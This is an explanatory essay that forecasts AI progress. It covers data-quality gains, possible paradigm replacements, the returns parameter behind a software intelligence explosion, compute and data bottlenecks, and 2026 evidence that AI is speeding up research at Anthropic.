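In the September 2026 experiment, six years of improvements in text produced a 12-fold gain, which gives a rough idea of how large a general jump could be. A company that made all of those improvements at once would have gained about eight months of progress at the current pace. The figure could be higher for a company that also buys expert-written material, or lower if the gain shrinks with scale. Forethought cites work in which filtering out poor text helped small training runs but hurt runs that used enough compute.

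Money and exclusive access matter most here. A company that buys the only good records of some kind of work could jump ahead in that work without a better algorithm or more processors. Its lead might be short, since competitors can train on the new model's answers unless the company prevents them.

### If the whole approach is occasionally replaced

The threefold result at 10^22 FLOP is nearly useless for predicting a replacement of the existing approach, because it concerns an improvement to that approach. A forecaster would have to estimate how often replacements happen and how large they are. Since deep learning took off in 2012, language modelling has had one clear case, the Transformer displacing the LSTM. If replacements come at random, once every 14 years on average, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 30%. But a single event is weak evidence about the rate, and the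 usual 95% range for the rate gives a five-year chance of anywhere from 1% to 86%.

The possible jump is also much larger than in the other worlds. Byrnes's guess that a brain-like algorithm would need a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute implies a jump of at least two years of progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers how AI could make 30 years of progress in one year. That would take an efficiency gain of 30 orders of magnitude, or a new approach that greatly raises capability without a large increase in effective compute. According to the paper, the new approach is the more likely route.

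Extrapolating a trend line misses the possibility of a large jump, because the most likely outcome in any given year is no replacement. The forecast needs a separate probability for a jump, such as the 10% that Greenblatt gives to a sudden gain of at least two years of progress.

Warning might come from an unusual method with a steep scaling curve, or from a partial version that succeeds in a small field. Byrnes expects much less warning than Greenblatt does. Their disagreement also matters for predicting who could make the jump. A small team could do it if the new approach needs little compute, but if early versions work only on huge clusters, the few companies that lead today will probably build them first.

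### AI that improves its own software

All four worlds assume that people do most of the research. If AI systems take over that research, better AI could produce better research, which would produce still better AI. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of this kind that continues without additional hardware.

The main argument for it is in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought. The argument begins with a toy model in which a fixed set of processors runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same processors can run two researchers.

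The next doubling is harder, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. If it takes 6 papers, two researchers need 3 months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. But if the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Each takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the model reaches infinite efficiency after 8 months. In reality, physical limits would stop it long before then.

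The returns parameter, r, expresses the difference between these cases. Doubling the cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. To double efficiency, researchers must therefore multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one. Since each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, the time it takes changes by a factor of

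2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r = 1, this factor is 1 and efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The toy model's two cases correspond to r = 0.63 and r = 1.7.

Progress can be fast for a while even when it is slowing down. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings together give a 32-fold gain in about ten months. If r is 3 instead, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

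### Estimating r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a log scale. In Tadepalli's calculation, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. Forethought cites central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. It raised these figures to a range of 1 to 4 to allow for better training after the main run and for new capabilities. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers in a software explosion would not have the growing supply of hardware for experiments that past researchers had.

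That range includes both outcomes, and the inputs are rough. For example, counting staff leaves out academic research that companies use. Nobody has measured r with AI doing the research.

The simple model also treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute does on tasks AI can perform, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the overall pace of research, while if only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more tasks.

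An explosion requires returns above 1 in both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he does not treat that figure as the probability of an explosion because the inputs are so uncertain. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

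In this model, AI is more likely to run short of speed gains than of new abilities, although Tadepalli counts better work on the same task as a speed gain.

### Compute as a bottleneck

Researchers need compute to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain that the answer depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If research needs thinking and experiments in fairly fixed proportions, a growing population of AI researchers will soon be waiting for processors. If careful planning can make up for fewer experiments, the loop can continue.

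In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider a case between these extremes. They assume that research output is proportional to the cube root of the number of researchers and to the two-thirds power of compute, because roughly two thirds of research spending goes on compute. A thousand times as many AI researchers would then do only ten times as much research on the same processors. The assumption divides r by three, which lowers their central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts every estimate they examined below 1.

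Forethought's 2025 paper suggests that AI researchers could get around the problem by removing mistakes before running an experiment, stopping unpromising runs early and relying on smaller models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. These methods should help, but no one knows whether they would triple the value of each experiment.

Ho raises a separate objection in Epoch AI's newsletter, which would apply even if experiments were free. Much past software progress came from using a few scale-dependent methods in ever larger training runs. Models of the loop attribute that progress to research effort and so overestimate r. With hardware fixed, AI researchers could not rely on larger runs to make old discoveries more valuable.

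Ho also thinks the usual estimates of software progress are too low. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r roughly doubles. But if half of that growth, on a log scale, would disappear without larger training runs, r falls back to about where it started. Ho considers an explosion less likely than before but still possible, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software in one year at about 15%. Such a gain would equal nearly three years of current growth in effective compute.

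Forethought accepts much of this. Its September 2026 article on data says that if progress would be half as fast with constant training compute, r would be half as large, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". But its notes on scale-dependent algorithms say that larger training runs may make whole groups of new methods useful. An explosion that began when companies could train with 10^32 FLOP might therefore benefit from many improvements that don't work at 10^27 FLOP.

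It also matters whether a method needs a lot of compute to discover or only to be useful. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, published by Epoch AI, Sanderson and colleagues wrote that the largest past advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that the three largest had all first appeared at tiny scale. The base Transformer's original training run supports the commenter, since it used 30 million times less compute than a run of 10^26 FLOP. So fixed hardware might not stop AI researchers from making such a discovery, although it would limit how much they gained from it.

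### Data as a bottleneck

If most recent progress came from better data, an explosion also depends on whether AI can keep improving its own training data. Forethought's September 2026 article argues that a shortage of data would slow the feedback loop but not stop it from accelerating. The amount of data is the smallest difficulty, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same text in many experiments.

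Data quality is harder to improve. Developers now improve it largely by drawing on what people already know. An AI that has passed the best human experts can't improve this way and has to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one. Forethought expects this to cause a one-time slowdown in progress when data reach the level of the best human work.

New methods also create a disadvantage for AI, which the article calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, discussions and programs. When an AI invents a successor, no such collection will exist, and AI learns poorly from a few documents. It might match human researchers in using existing methods but fall behind them in using its own inventions, until it has produced enough practice material or can learn from less.

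Forethought argues that these delays slow every step by about the same proportion. In the toy model that accelerates, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If every doubling takes 50% longer, those become 3, 2.25 and 1.7 months. The whole sequence then takes 12 months instead of 8, but it still speeds up. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the duration.

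The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If it does, each doubling in this example takes three quarters as long as the last. If the handicap grew by more than a third with every doubling, the acceleration would disappear. That could happen if each generation of AI needed examples much harder to create and check than the previous generation's. Training on problems with checkable answers has already produced data better than human work in some areas, but research judgement is harder to check than a proof or a program.

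### Fast acceleration without a jump

This kind of explosion would not require a jump. Forethought's 2025 paper stresses that its argument relies on ordinary software improvements that feed back into research, without a sudden advance in any one of them. A forecaster could see the pace rising before it became extreme, but a true jump might be over before anyone measured a change in pace.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI progress is speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks studying AI's effect on research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that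 faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

If a company doubles its pace for a year, it ends the year one year ahead of its earlier trend, even if no month brought more than a twelfth of the gain. On a graph with one point a year, this would look the same as a sudden jump of one year's progress.

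Doubling the pace once does not show that r is above 1, because AI tools could bring a single large speed-up after which progress stays fast but does not accelerate further. In *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), Forethought reports speculative estimates that automating software research would initially make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Anthropic's hardware was also growing, so its experience does not show what would happen if hardware were fixed. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily mean the next will take less time, especially if testing becomes more expensive.

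Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. The extrapolation deserves attention, but it depends on whether the acceleration does compound. Repeated measurements would help settle this by showing whether each further doubling of the pace takes less time than the last.

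Acceleration could still reach users as a series of jumps. Training a leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought. If software efficiency doubles every month, each new model has an eightfold gain over its predecessor, equal to about six months of progress at today's rate. If it doubles every five days, there are 18 doublings in three months, equal to more than three years of progress. Companies could use some of the efficiency gain to shorten training, which would make the jumps smaller. Forethought recommends that companies measure software progress continuously and share the results with trusted outsiders, who would otherwise see only the finished models.

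### New approaches or more multipliers

An explosion made of many small multipliers would be much easier to follow than one in which AI researchers replaced the whole approach. Results in theoretical computer science show that AI can find ideas that experts missed for decades, but a new idea does not always bring a large gain.

The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, is a good example. The standard fast algorithm dates from 1965 and takes about n log n steps for n measurements. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer steps, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. In November OpenAI proved that, in the standard model for counting these steps, the minimum number is about n times the square root of log n.

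The ratio between the old and new counts is the square root of log n. With logarithms to base 2, that is about 4.5 for a million measurements and 6.3 for a trillion. These counts ignore constant factors, which could easily cancel a saving of that size on a real computer. The discovery is new in kind, but its advantage grows too slowly with scale to bring a large gain on any realistic problem. The proof also rules out any further improvement of this type.

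Another case from November is an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points of a network with the smallest total weight. Its human co-authors credited AI with the main ideas. The algorithm makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades. The best previous guaranteed running time without random choices was longer by a factor of at most 4 for any network that could exist in practice.

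These results weaken the view that AI researchers can only tune what people have already invented. But they are poor evidence about the size of future gains in machine learning, because decades of work had left little room for faster methods on either problem. The 1995 algorithm for maximum cut shows that a new idea can bring a large improvement when earlier methods are far from the limit, but nobody knows how far today's learning methods are from their own limit.

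Mathematics also suits AI researchers because a computer can check a proof with little compute, whereas testing a new learning method requires training runs. Testing a thousand candidates with 10^22 FLOP each uses a tenth of the compute of one frontier run, while testing them with 10^24 FLOP each uses as much as ten frontier runs. On fixed hardware, AI researchers would therefore most easily find multipliers that show up in small tests. To find a replacement that works only at large scale, they would need a theory that predicts which methods improve with size, or enough early evidence to justify a large run.
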